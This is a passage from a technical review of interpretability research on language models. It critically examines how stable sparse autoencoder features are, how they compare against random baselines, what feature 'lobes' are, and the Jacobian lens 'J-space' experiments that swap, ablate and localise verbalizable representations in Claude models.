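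Ablations can have quite specific effects. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) examines in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. It reports that zeroing nine selected features at the last position of the prompt lowered accuracy on one task from 100 to 18.4 per cent, while zeroing nine other features with similar firing rates and strengths left it at 93.6 per cent on average. The researchers added the SAE's reconstruction error back after each ablation, so inaccurate reconstruction can't explain the drop.

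On an instrumental view, the features are a useful summary of the activations, and other summaries might be just as useful. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) call them a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space". Someone who holds this view can accept the results of all the interventions. The nine features may carry most of the information the model needs for the task, but a different set of directions spanning the same subspace would have carried it too.

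If the features an SAE finds are variables that belong to the network, they shouldn't change when we train another SAE on the same network with different random starting weights or a different number of features. They should also differ from the features the same method finds in an untrained network.

### Changing the random seed

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on the same activations, in the same order, from one MLP of the language model Pythia 160M. The researchers paired each feature of one SAE with a feature of the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They did this once with the encoder weights and once with the decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared if both pairings matched it to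 the same feature and both similarities were at least 0.7.

Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained with different random seeds shared only 42 per cent of their features. Among nine SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35 per cent of one SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. For Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with different seeds and dictionaries of 131,000 features shared 30 per cent. The overlap was smaller for larger dictionaries and increased with longer training.

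Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret, so a clear label doesn't guarantee that another run would find the same feature. For example, one feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted quite accurately when it would fire, but its closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of about 0.1.

Song and colleagues are more optimistic, and report a consistency of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language model activations. This is an average similarity over all pairs, so it isn't comparable with a share of matched features. The average could be 0.80 if two thirds of the pairs matched perfectly and the rest had a similarity of 0.4. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with the standard penalty were more consistent across seeds than TopK SAEs, while Song and colleagues found the opposite in their simulation.

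Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the most informative reply in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature of one SAE reappeared in the other 95. The average was about 75 per cent, but few features were close to it, since many reappeared in almost every SAE and a smaller group in almost none. The average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figure, perhaps partly because the dictionaries were half the size and the comparison used only decoder directions.

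Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The fourfold ratio roughly compensated for how rarely unstable features fire. Unstable features tended to respond to the surface form of words. Automatically generated descriptions mentioned substrings for 39 per cent of unstable features, compared with 11 per cent of stable ones.

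Gerasimov and colleagues argue that the unstable features lie in a region that is the same in every run, and that each run divides this region along different axes. A classifier that recognised unstable features by their directions in one SAE worked about as well in another, which supports this. But the region's effective dimension is about 60 per cent of the whole space's, so even a random direction would have about 60 per cent of its squared length inside it.

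SAEs also need more data to learn stable features than to score well on the usual quality measures. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For the language model Gemma 2 2B, training on 5 million tokens gave reconstruction close to the reference's, but only 2 per cent of the features strictly matched. With 50 million tokens, 29 per cent did. Better training methods may help. In ordinary SAEs, a feature's encoder weights can be almost perpendicular to its decoder direction, and *Aligned Training* (2026) reports significantly more consistent features when training prevents this.

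The seed experiments are therefore evidence against treating a whole dictionary as a list of the network's variables, but they are weaker evidence against some features than others. A feature that recurs in 95 out of 96 runs isn't an arbitrary choice of axis, though it could be this stable and still reflect the text more than the network.

### Changing the size of the dictionary

Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and added features from larger SAEs to smaller ones. If adding a feature improved the reconstruction, the feature carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the reconstruction got worse, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the combined SAE counted it twice.

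Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smallest SAE reconstructed activations much less accurately when that feature was active. Other features were finer versions of features in the smallest SAE. Bricken and colleagues had already seen a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, split into three in a larger dictionary, one each for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text.

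Some features in larger SAEs resembled combinations of several features in a smaller one, as in the blue square example. Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" described each of 49,152 directions with about four of its own 2,304 features. It broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words that begin with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the correct feature from five candidates 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

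Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features. The evidence that the lists are incomplete is strong, since the small SAEs clearly missed some features, but the evidence that the features are divisible is weaker, because the meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in their directions. Even a perfect breakdown wouldn't rule out a variable for Einstein. The network could compute one and store it along a direction that overlaps with "scientist" and "German", so that later layers treat Einstein partly like other German scientists. Testing this would require checking whether later layers respond to the Einstein direction in ways that its parts don't predict.

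### Untrained networks and random directions

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained SAEs on copies of those models with random weights, a control missing from Saha and colleagues' work on vision models. For each SAE, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 features. Given passages with certain words marked, it then used the descriptions to judge whether the marks showed where each feature fired.

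In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. The scores fell almost to chance when the researchers replaced each word's vector with fresh noise every time the word occurred, so good scores depend on the input. Heap and colleagues suggest that text already has a sparse structure, since most words and subjects are rare, and that a random network passes this structure on or even strengthens it.

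In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as we would expect if they represented more abstract properties, whereas in random networks they still responded to only one or a few words. Interpretability scores can also separate trained from random networks in some cases. They did so in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer transformer, and the gap was larger in the small Pythia models than in the large ones. Heap and colleagues say explicitly that SAEs may capture much more from a trained network, but their result means that a good average interpretability score can't show this.

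In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In the first version, they froze the decoder directions at random values and trained the rest of the SAE on activations from Gemma 2 2B. In the second, they froze the encoder. In the third, they trained the decoder but kept each direction's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or more.

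They conclude that these baselines match ordinary SAEs on the standard measures. This holds best for the third version, which scored 0.88 for interpretability against 0.90 for the ordinary SAE. It also did as well or better at editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing which language it says Parisians speak. But a cosine similarity of 0.8 leaves 36 per cent of a direction's squared length free to change, so those directions are only partly random. With completely random decoder directions, the editing score fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6, and in one type of SAE the share of variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Completely random directions matched the ordinary SAE only on the test of whether a single feature could identify a concept, such as the sentiment of a text, and only in some cases, with both scoring 0.70.

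The SAE's learned directions get an editing score of 0.73, but random directions get 0.6. Learning the directions therefore helps, but much less than the raw score suggests, and 0.73 is weaker evidence that the SAE has found the model's variables than it would be without that baseline. Steering results should also be compared with results from random directions.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on simulated activations, where they knew the true features. They placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. All four types of SAE explained 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common ones. This also limits the case against realism, because if SAEs can miss most of the features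 that exist, differences between their results show that the method is unreliable, not that the network has no variables to find.

### Lobes of features

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *The Geometry of Concepts* that features that fire in the same documents also point in similar directions. They describe the resulting groups as modules, which they call "lobes". Their abstract describes a code and mathematics lobe as "akin to functional lobes seen in neural fMRI images", though they also write that their analogies aren't meant to be precise.

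They used an SAE with about 16,000 features, trained on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They ran 50,000 documents through the model, divided the text into blocks of 256 tokens, and recorded which features fired in each block. For every pair of features A and B, they then calculated how strongly the two tend to occur together. The measure that worked best was the phi coefficient:

φ = (both × neither − only A × only B) / √(A × not A × B × not B),

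where each term is a number of blocks. Suppose A and B each fire in 20 of 100 blocks and fire together in 15. Then neither fires in 75 blocks, each fires without the other in 5, and φ = (15 × 75 − 5 × 5) / 1,600 = 0.69. If they fired independently, we would expect them to coincide in 4 blocks, which gives φ = 0.

A clustering algorithm divided the features into lobes using only these numbers. With two lobes, one fired mostly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and another for scientific papers.

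The algorithm never used the features' directions, so Li and colleagues could test whether the lobes also differ in direction. They clustered the features again by cosine similarity and measured how well the two groupings agreed. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above chance, which they estimated by shuffling the labels of the second grouping. They also trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction, and it beat classifiers trained on random directions by 74 standard deviations.

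Features that fire together do tend to point in similar directions. This link doesn't depend on the choice of axes, since rotating the residual stream leaves every angle unchanged. But with 16,000 features, even a weak link would be many standard deviations from chance, so a large number of standard deviations is strong evidence that the link exists, not that it is strong. Random directions are also an easy baseline to beat, because they ignore everything the SAE has learned about the text.

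### Topic or computation

Li and colleagues call the lobes functional because the features in each lobe fire together, which is a much weaker condition than serving the same function. Two features can fire in the same 256 tokens because both concern things that programs contain, such as curly brackets and variable names, even if the model uses them for unrelated purposes. A feature that helps the model close a bracket in code and one that helps it close a quotation in a novel might serve very similar functions but end up in different lobes. The lobes seem to reflect topics, and Li and colleagues named them after the types of document in which they were most active.

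Features could point in similar directions simply because they fire on the same topic. If every activation on code contains some common component, a sparsity penalty may favour mixing that component into each code feature over giving it a separate feature, just as it favours "blue square" over "blue" and "square". All the code features would then point partly the same way. The link between features firing together and having similar directions is weaker in layer 0 than in layer 12, which suggests that the network's processing also contributes to the similarity. Looking for lobes in a network with random weights would show how much it contributes.

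Simply ablating a lobe is a poor test of whether it is a separate module, because the test would succeed whatever the network was like. The features of the code lobe are mostly inactive on ordinary English, and zeroing a feature that is already at zero changes nothing. Removing the code lobe would therefore harm performance on code but not on English, and removing the English lobe would probably do the reverse. This double dissociation would appear even if one set of weights did all the processing for both.

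A useful experiment would vary topic and computation separately. For example, the model could do arithmetic in a program and in a short story, and make verbs agree with their subjects in a comment in the program and in the story. If the lobe carries information about code as a topic, removing it should harm both tasks in the program and neither in the story. If it does mathematics, removing it should harm arithmetic in both settings but not verb agreement. The experiment should compare the lobe with other sets of features of the same size, firing rate and strength, as in the ablation of nine features. Averaging over many pairs of tasks, as Han and colleagues did for neurons, would also help.

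Li and colleagues report no ablation, and nobody else seems to have published one for these lobes. The closest evidence concerns much smaller groups of features. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* reports that some of the features important for in-context learning recur across tasks and are distinct from the features selected for facts about particular things. These groups seem to be divided by computation more than the lobes are. Showing that the two groups are separate modules would still require at least a double dissociation between them.

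## The J-space: how the split is computed and what interventions on it show

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds activations from a few directions, as sparse autoencoders do, but calculates the directions from the model itself, one for each token in its vocabulary. Moving an activation along the "spider" direction makes the model, on average, more likely to output "spider" at that point or later. The J-space is the set of activations that can be built from a small number of these directions.

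The Anthropic team ran most of its experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and also checked the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5. The word "workspace" in the title comes from a theory about the brain in which information becomes conscious once many specialised processes can use it.

### The Jacobian lens

Let h be the activation at some layer and position, and let z be the last layer's activation at the same position or a later one. If we change h by a small amount δ, z changes by approximately Aδ, where A is the Jacobian matrix ∂z/∂h. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number in z changes with the j-th number in h.

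This matrix is different for each prompt and each pair of positions, so Gurnee and colleagues average it over 1,000 passages of ordinary text:

J = average of ∂z/∂h over all passages and pairs of positions.

Averaging across passages shrinks effects that occur in only one context. Suppose a direction raises the score of "spider" by 1 in all ten passages, and raises the score of "eight" by 3 in just one of them, because that passage asks how many legs a spider has. The average increase is 1 for "spider" and 0.3 for "eight", so the direction is treated mainly as a direction for "spider".

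A transformer calculates its word scores by multiplying the last activation by the unembedding matrix U, which has one row per token. If u is the row for "spider", the matching direction at the earlier layer is

v = uJ.

Ignoring a normalisation step before the unembedding, a small change δ raises the score of "spider" by about v·δ on average. Each row of UJ therefore gives a direction for one token. To read an activation h, the researchers calculate Jh, apply the normalisation and U, and list the highest-scoring tokens. They call this tool the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

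In a two-dimensional example, let u = (1, 0) and let J have rows (0.5, 1) and (0, 0.5). Then v = (0.5, 1), and the activation (0, 2) scores 2 for "spider". Its first coordinate, the only one the unembedding uses for that word, is still zero, but later layers will move the information there. The older logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, multiplies h by U directly and would give 0. It assumes that directions mean the same thing in every layer, which is roughly true only towards the end of the model.

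A third method, the tuned lens, fits a linear map at each layer to predict the model's final output. It predicts the next token better than the J-lens at every depth, but it tends to miss intermediate steps. On a prompt with the answer "red" and the unspoken intermediate step "Mars", the tuned lens gave "red" from about two fifths of the way through the model. The J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". Across six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, the J-lens found those steps most reliably, though the logit lens came close on two sets. On two-step questions, removing J-lens directions disturbed the output about twice as much as removing directions from either of the other methods.

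The method also works outside Claude. *J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, applies it to an open Gemma model with 34 layers and the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The J-lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, while "spider" appeared in the logit lens only after layer 26. The method may be harder to apply to small models, since *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports an unsuccessful attempt. Even in Claude, the readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

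The lens vectors measure what a change in activations would do, so they could include dormant directions like the one Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2's MLP. A reading such as "spider" at the right moment is some evidence against this, because it shows that the model's activations do vary along that direction.

### From word directions to the J-space

A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the lens vectors form an overcomplete dictionary. They typically span the whole stream, which means that any activation is a weighted sum of them and projecting it onto their span would leave no remainder.

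Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that are sums of at most k lens vectors with nonnegative coefficients. They usually set k to 25 or less. For any other activation, the J-space component is the nearest point in the J-space, and the remainder is the activation minus that component. A greedy algorithm called gradient pursuit approximates the nearest point by choosing lens vectors one at a time.

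The same activation can split differently depending on k, the number of dictionary vectors the analyst allows. Suppose the dictionary contains the two standard axes and the diagonal, and the activation is (3, 1). If k is 1, the nearest point is (3, 0) and the remainder is (0, 1). If k is 2, two of the vectors combine to give (3, 1) exactly, and the remainder is zero.

The example also shows that the J-space isn't a subspace, since with k = 1 it contains (3, 0) and (0, 1) but not their sum. *J-Space* describes the general shape as a union of many low-dimensional cones. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) stress in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the J-space isn't a set of neurons either, because the same units also carry everything outside it.

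Gurnee and colleagues call the choice of k "somewhat arbitrary" and vary it between experiments, but they have a reason for values around 25. In the middle layers, adding lens vectors improved the reconstruction of a typical activation more than adding random directions did, until there were about 25. At that number, the lens vectors explained at most 10 percentage points more of the variance than random directions did.

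Several of the 25 active vectors can belong to one topic, so they don't necessarily represent 25 separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words so far appeared among the top 25 readings at any comma, even counting all the middle and late layers together. In a single layer, only one or two appeared.

The split also depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. "Blackmail" is more than one token in Claude's vocabulary, so it has no lens vector, and the lens shows only "black". A direction representing blackmail would therefore fall partly into the remainder, even if the model could easily talk about blackmail.

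To get around this, Gurnee and colleagues built vectors for about 12,700 whole words from the activations just before each word would appear. Swapping the Tchaikovsky vector for the Beethoven one changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German. Swapping the lens vectors for the names' first tokens didn't change the answer this way. So the J-space, as they define it, leaves out some representations that behave like the ones it includes.

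### Swapping what the model reports

The main intervention swaps two concepts within one activation. The researchers take two lens vectors, such as those for "soccer" and "rugby", and find the weighted sum of them that best approximates the activation. They then swap the two weights and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. An activation with 2 units of soccer and 0.5 of rugby ends up with 0.5 of soccer and 2 of rugby. Unlike activation patching, this doesn't require a second input.

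In the first experiment, the researchers told the model to think of a sport and then name it. It answered "soccer", and after the swap it answered "rugby". They repeated this for 14 categories, choosing replacements that were not among the model's ten most likely answers.

To compare the J-space with the rest of the activation, the researchers needed a representation of each concept that didn't come from the lens. They recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about" the concept, subtracted the average for 100 other concepts, and split the result into a J-space component and a remainder, using k = 16. The J-space component accounted for a median of 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. The table compares swaps along this component with swaps along the remainder, and includes results from a similar experiment on two-step questions.

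| | Verbal report | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Success means that the new answer is | among the top five | the top answer |
| Lens vectors allowed (k) | 16 | 25 |
| Variance in the J-space component | 6–7% | roughly 10–15% |
| Success with the original lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Success with the J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Success with the remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Success with the remainder, J-space coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

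The contrast in verbal report is less surprising than the variance figure makes it look, because the researchers rescaled all the changes to the same size. A component with 6 or 7 per cent of the variance is only about a quarter as long as the whole vector, so the rescaling enlarged it almost fourfold relative to the remainder. The experiment shows that a change to this component affects the answer far more than a change of the same size to the remainder, but not how much each part contributes at its natural size.

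Much of the result also follows from how the researchers chose the directions. They selected lens vectors because changes along them make words more likely, so swapping "soccer" for "rugby" should make the model more likely to say "rugby". The remainder is what is left after removing the best matches among these vectors, so we would expect it to have less effect.

In a second experiment on report, the researchers told the model that they might have planted a thought in its activations and asked what it noticed. They then added one lens vector, such as the one for "lightning", at the positions of the user's message. The model named the concept in most trials, but it didn't say the word earlier in its reply. The added vector therefore made the word available for a later question without making the model say it at the first opportunity. Adding only the J-space component of a concept worked nearly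 as well, but adding the remainder seldom worked, even at several times the strength.

### Swapping the middle step of an inference

Silent reasoning is not part of the J-space's definition. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to get from webs to spiders and from spiders to 8. The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the J-lens in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

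Swapping in the lens vector for "ant" moved the answer to the number of legs an ant has, not towards the word "ant", so later layers must have used the new concept to look up a fact. Across 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the right new answer in 54 per cent of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping the middle step, the animal, took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model uses the animal before it has computed the number. If the vector for "ant" overlapped with the one for "6", so that the animal swap inserted the answer directly, both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

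Arithmetic provides a stricter test because the same number can be used at different steps of a calculation. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Sonnet 4.5 passes through 21 and 42 before reaching 49. Swapping 42 for 63 made the model favour 70, which is 63 + 7. Swapping 21 for 63 made it favour 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The same inserted number led to different answers because different steps remained, so overlap between the vectors for 63 and the answer can't explain both results.

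A test that didn't use the lens also showed the order of the steps. For the same sum in Opus 4.5, the researchers calculated the difference between the average activations for two values of an intermediate result and added it to one layer at a time. Changing 21 altered the answer at about 71 per cent of the model's depth, changing 42 at about 79 per cent, and changing 49 only in the last few layers. These are the same depths where the numbers rose to the top of the J-lens.

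But the first addition doesn't seem to take place in the J-space. In Sonnet, swapping the lens coordinates of 4 or 17 had almost no effect, while swapping those of their sum did have one. The J-space seems to hold some of the results the model passes from one step to the next, and the layers can produce those results from information outside it.

A swap can also change a plan. After "The soldier marched into the night", the model ended its next line with "the coming fight". The lens already showed "fight" at the start of that line, and swapping it for "light" changed the ending to "the morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, so the model had been using the planned word to choose the word before it.

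### Why the researchers hold coordinates fixed

These examples show that lens vectors matter for reasoning, but other parts of the activation might matter just as much. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the split with 90 two-step questions. For each middle step, such as China, they averaged activations over prompts that implied it through different clues and asked different things about it, then subtracted the average for all the middle steps. With k = 25, the J-space component changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials, about as often as the original lens vectors did. The remainder changed it in 28 per cent.

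That 28 per cent could come from a separate route to the answer. It could also arise because changing the remainder leads a later layer to write the new concept into the J-space, which then changes the answer. To test which, the researchers changed the remainder while holding the relevant J-space coordinates at their values from the undisturbed run.

Suppose an activation is (a, b), where a is its J-space coordinate and b is the remainder. The next layer replaces a with a + b, and the output depends only on this sum. Changing b from 0 to 1 therefore changes the output. If we hold the sum at the value it had when b was 0, the effect disappears. If the output also depended on b directly, part of the effect would remain.

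In the two-step questions, success fell from 28 to 6 per cent, so most of the remainder's effect depended on a later change in the J-space. This drop is stronger evidence than the comparison between 61 and 28 per cent, because it concerns the route the information takes.

Holding the J-space coordinates fixed keeps the original concept in place, so the later layers receive China in the J-space and France in the remainder. The result shows that the output usually follows the J-space when the two conflict. It doesn't quite prove that the remainder has no route of its own to the output, because the remainder might still contribute when the two agree.

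The choice of k matters here too. Since the lens vectors can span the whole stream, the remainder still overlaps with many vectors that the algorithm left out. Raising k would move some of the remainder into the J-space component, and the 28 per cent might fall. Repeating the experiment with different values of k would show how sharp the boundary is between the J-space component and the remainder.

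### One swap for different questions

If later layers share a representation of France, replacing it with the representation of China should work whatever the question is. Gurnee and colleagues made this swap in prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and the answers changed to Beijing, Chinese and Asia.

They then tested four countries, four months, four animals and four number words, with four kinds of question for each category. This gave 192 trials, and the swap made the intended answer the model's top output in 76 of them. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101.

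The success rate varied widely between categories. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 swaps between countries worked, but none of the 48 between number words did. Months and animals together had 34 successes in 96 trials. After a failed swap, the model usually still gave the correct answer for the original word.

Swaps were more likely to succeed when the original concept had been strongly present along its lens vector beforehand. Swaps of small whole numbers may have worked less well because the model doesn't use the J-space for them in such questions, or because its working representation of a number doesn't align with the vector for the number word. The successful swaps of 21 and 42 in the arithmetic problem show that the two do align for some numbers in some tasks. The results are good evidence that the model has a shared representation of countries that several processes can use, but at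 best partial evidence of one for the other categories.

### Routine use of the same information

The definition of the J-space doesn't imply that a swap should leave some tasks unaffected. Because its directions promote words, they might seem likely to matter whenever a model writes text. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with passages written in a language, such as Spanish, that the text never named. They swapped Spanish for another language in the J-space at the positions of the question, then gave the model four kinds of task.

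- Asked which language the passage was in, the model answered "French" instead of "Spanish".
- Asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it answered "Victor Hugo" instead of "García Márquez".
- Asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.
- Asked whether the passage switched languages partway through, it still noticed an inserted French sentence.

Over eight passages, the swap changed the answers to the first two kinds of question in essentially every trial and left the other two largely unaffected. The name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often in all four tasks, so its absence from some of them can't explain the difference. However, the swap covered only the tokens of the question. A model that continues a passage can still attend to the passage, where its representation of Spanish was intact. Swapping the language there as well would be a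 more demanding test.

The second experiment used text with lines of roughly equal length. To continue it, a model has to track how many characters a line contains and start a new line at the right point. The researchers replaced every count in the forties with the corresponding count in the sixties, this time at every position.

When the model was asked for the length of a line, the swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. When it was asked for the first letter of that number, the swap changed its answer from F to S, even though the model never wrote the number. When the model continued the text instead, it broke the line in the same place as it did without the swap. The pattern was similar across 11 passages.

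We can conclude little from the lack of an effect on line breaks alone, because number words were almost absent from the lens while the model continued the text. The same problem arises when the code lobe is ablated on ordinary English. It is more informative that the model broke its lines correctly while the count was missing from the J-space, and that the count appeared there when a question required it. So the model can hold the same fact in two forms, and it can break lines without the J-space form.

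A further test showed that the two forms can occur separately. The researchers told the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python. This raised "python" in the J-lens readings but barely moved a Python-code probe with its J-space component removed. Real Python code moved the probe strongly. In the reverse case, a past-tense sentence moved the tense probe by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the list of J-lens readings.

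### Removing the J-space

Swaps test one concept at a time. For a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues found the ten most active lens vectors at every position in a range of layers and removed the activation's projection onto each. They left out the vectors for the ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation wouldn't just delete the word the model was about to output. "Light", "medium" and "heavy" ablations covered different ranges of layers.

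Heavy ablation reduced accuracy on two-step questions from near perfect to near zero. On ordinary text, the model's next-token predictions changed much less at most positions. Where they changed, the original prediction often depended on something the model had to infer from the context, such as the nationality of the botanist a species was named after.

For the medium range, the researchers also ran a control that removed random directions. In a stream with several thousand dimensions, ten random directions carry less than 1 per cent of an activation's squared length on average, while the ten most active lens vectors should carry considerably more. The model might therefore withstand the control simply because removing random directions changes the activation so little.

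Gurnee and colleagues did match the sizes of the disturbances in another experiment, in which the model described its own stream of consciousness. Removing the J-space directions made the descriptions detached and mechanical, but other disturbances of equal size left them close to normal. The same happened when the model described another person's experience. At least for this kind of writing, the size of the disturbance doesn't explain the effect.

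The team then tested fourteen tasks. The table groups them by the effect of ablation on Sonnet 4.5.

| Effect of the ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or none, even when heavy | Multiple-choice questions (MMLU), finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage (SQuAD), judging sentiment, judging grammaticality (CoLA) |
| Well below the level of intact Haiku 4.5 | Decoding a Caesar cipher, completing analogies, summarising, answering trivia questions, two-step reasoning, translating, writing sonnets |
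| Much more damage without written working than with it | School mathematics problems (GSM8K), tested in both ways |

Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a division between automatic and flexible processing. The mathematics results support this interpretation, because a model that writes out its intermediate results has less need to hold them internally. But trivia questions fit it poorly, because many need only one fact, and the researchers elsewhere list one-step recall among the tasks that don't require the J-space.

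The form of the answer may explain part of the pattern. Most of the tasks where performance held up require the model to choose an option, a label or a piece of the prompt, while most of those where it dropped require new text. Lens vectors reflect words the model may say later as well as next, so sparing the ten most likely next tokens doesn't protect words planned for later in a translation or a sonnet. So the ablation may remove future output as well as silent reasoning. Asking the same trivia questions in multiple-choice and open form would help separate the two. This objection is weaker for two-step questions, because the swaps show directly that the middle step matters.

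In another experiment, the effect of an ablation depended on the layer. The researchers used 63 prompts that implied something without naming it, such as a trip with croissants and the Louvre, and asked the model to name either the country or a different one. Removing the vector for "France" in the later middle layers made the model less likely to say "France" in both cases, as the definition predicts. Removing it in the earlier middle layers hardly affected the model's ability to name the country, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different one. An equally large disturbance along another country's vector had a much smaller effect. The model therefore seems to use the early representation of France to avoid saying the word, even though the researchers chose the direction because it makes the word more likely on average.

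## Whether the J-space is a separate part of the model

Swapping lens vectors changes what a model reports and how it reasons, and often leaves routine text unaffected. This shows that the model uses these directions, but not that they form a separate component. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* therefore also examines which layers, neurons and attention heads handle J-space content.

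Global workspace theory, which the title refers to, describes the brain as many specialised modules that work in parallel and mostly in isolation, plus a shared workspace that all of them can read. A workspace is therefore the opposite of an encapsulated module. If the J-space is a workspace, it can be a separate part only in a weaker sense, for example if certain attention heads mainly carry its contents. Evidence about the J-space alone can't show whether the rest of the model consists of modules.

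### The layers where the lens gives clear readings

For every pair of layers, Gurnee and colleagues checked whether tokens with similar lens vectors in one layer also have similar lens vectors in the other. The layers formed three blocks, made up of roughly the first third, a long middle stretch, and the last few layers. The researchers call the middle block, which runs from about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through the model, the workspace.

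After the first third of the layers, where the readings are noisy, each reading concentrates on a few tokens, and the same token often ranks first for several positions in a row. In the last few layers, the readings become predictions of the next token. The boundaries between these stages are probably less sharp than they look, because the team examined only 25 layers, and in some models the change is more gradual.

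All these measurements come from the lens, and the researchers accept that the pattern might be an artefact of it. The lens replaces everything between a layer and the end of the model with one averaged matrix, which is probably a cruder approximation for earlier layers. Those layers could therefore hold content that the model can put into words, but in a form the lens can't detect.

One experiment avoids this problem. The researchers took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a country, and replaced the country's input vector with a mixture of the vectors for two countries, A and B. At each layer they measured where the resulting activation h lay on the line between the activations for the pure inputs:

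position = (h − h_B)·(h_A − h_B) / ‖h_A − h_B‖².

The position is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. In the early layers, it rose smoothly with the share of A in the mixture. From about layer 38, it stayed near 0 or 1 and switched abruptly between them at some threshold. The result covers 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, had asked for a test like this in their commentary, because information seems to enter the brain's workspace in an all-or-none way.

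This is good evidence that something changes in the model near layer 38, since the calculation doesn't use the lens. But it measures the whole activation, most of which lies outside the J-space, and the J-space component became sharp only somewhat sooner than the whole. The experiment therefore supports a boundary between early and middle layers, but not one between the J-space and everything else in the middle layers, where routine processing also takes place.

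### How much the J-space holds

If only about 25 lens vectors are active at a time, concepts may be competing for a limited resource, which would be a reason to treat the J-space as one thing. But the number could also be small because only a few words are relevant at any moment.

To look for competition, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model lists of 80 words. When all the words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly all the animals in the list appeared among the top readings within the first few words, including animals the model hadn't read yet. When eight animals were followed by colours, a single colour displaced most of the animals. In lists made of four blocks of 20 words, each category stayed in the readings until its block ended, then disappeared within a few words. The old words disappeared because the category changed, not simply because the model had read further.

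A model that only tracked the current topic could also produce this apparent competition. If the lens vectors for animals overlap, a single representation of "animals" would raise all of them together, and they would all fall when the topic changed to colours. If representations of the animals lasted longer outside the J-space than in it, that would be better evidence that the J-space has a limit of its own.

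A test that gives the model two tasks at once is more informative. When told to think about two concepts, the model could keep both in the J-space at the same position, but it had difficulty doing multi-step arithmetic while keeping another concept in mind. A limit shared by both tasks would explain this. Dehaene and Naccache note that the drop in performance was moderate, and that it's unclear whether the limit resembles the one in people.

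Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, point out in a second commentary that the lens misses concepts without a single-token name. It could therefore undercount the concepts available to the model, and a limit on the number of active lens vectors isn't necessarily a limit on the number of concepts.

### How strongly the next layer responds

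The case for a broadcasting role rests mostly on the model's weights. Gurnee and colleagues first measured how strongly MLP layers respond to a direction v. They fed v by itself into the next layer's MLP and compared the length of the output with the result for random directions r:

gain = ‖MLP(v)‖ / median of ‖MLP(r)‖.

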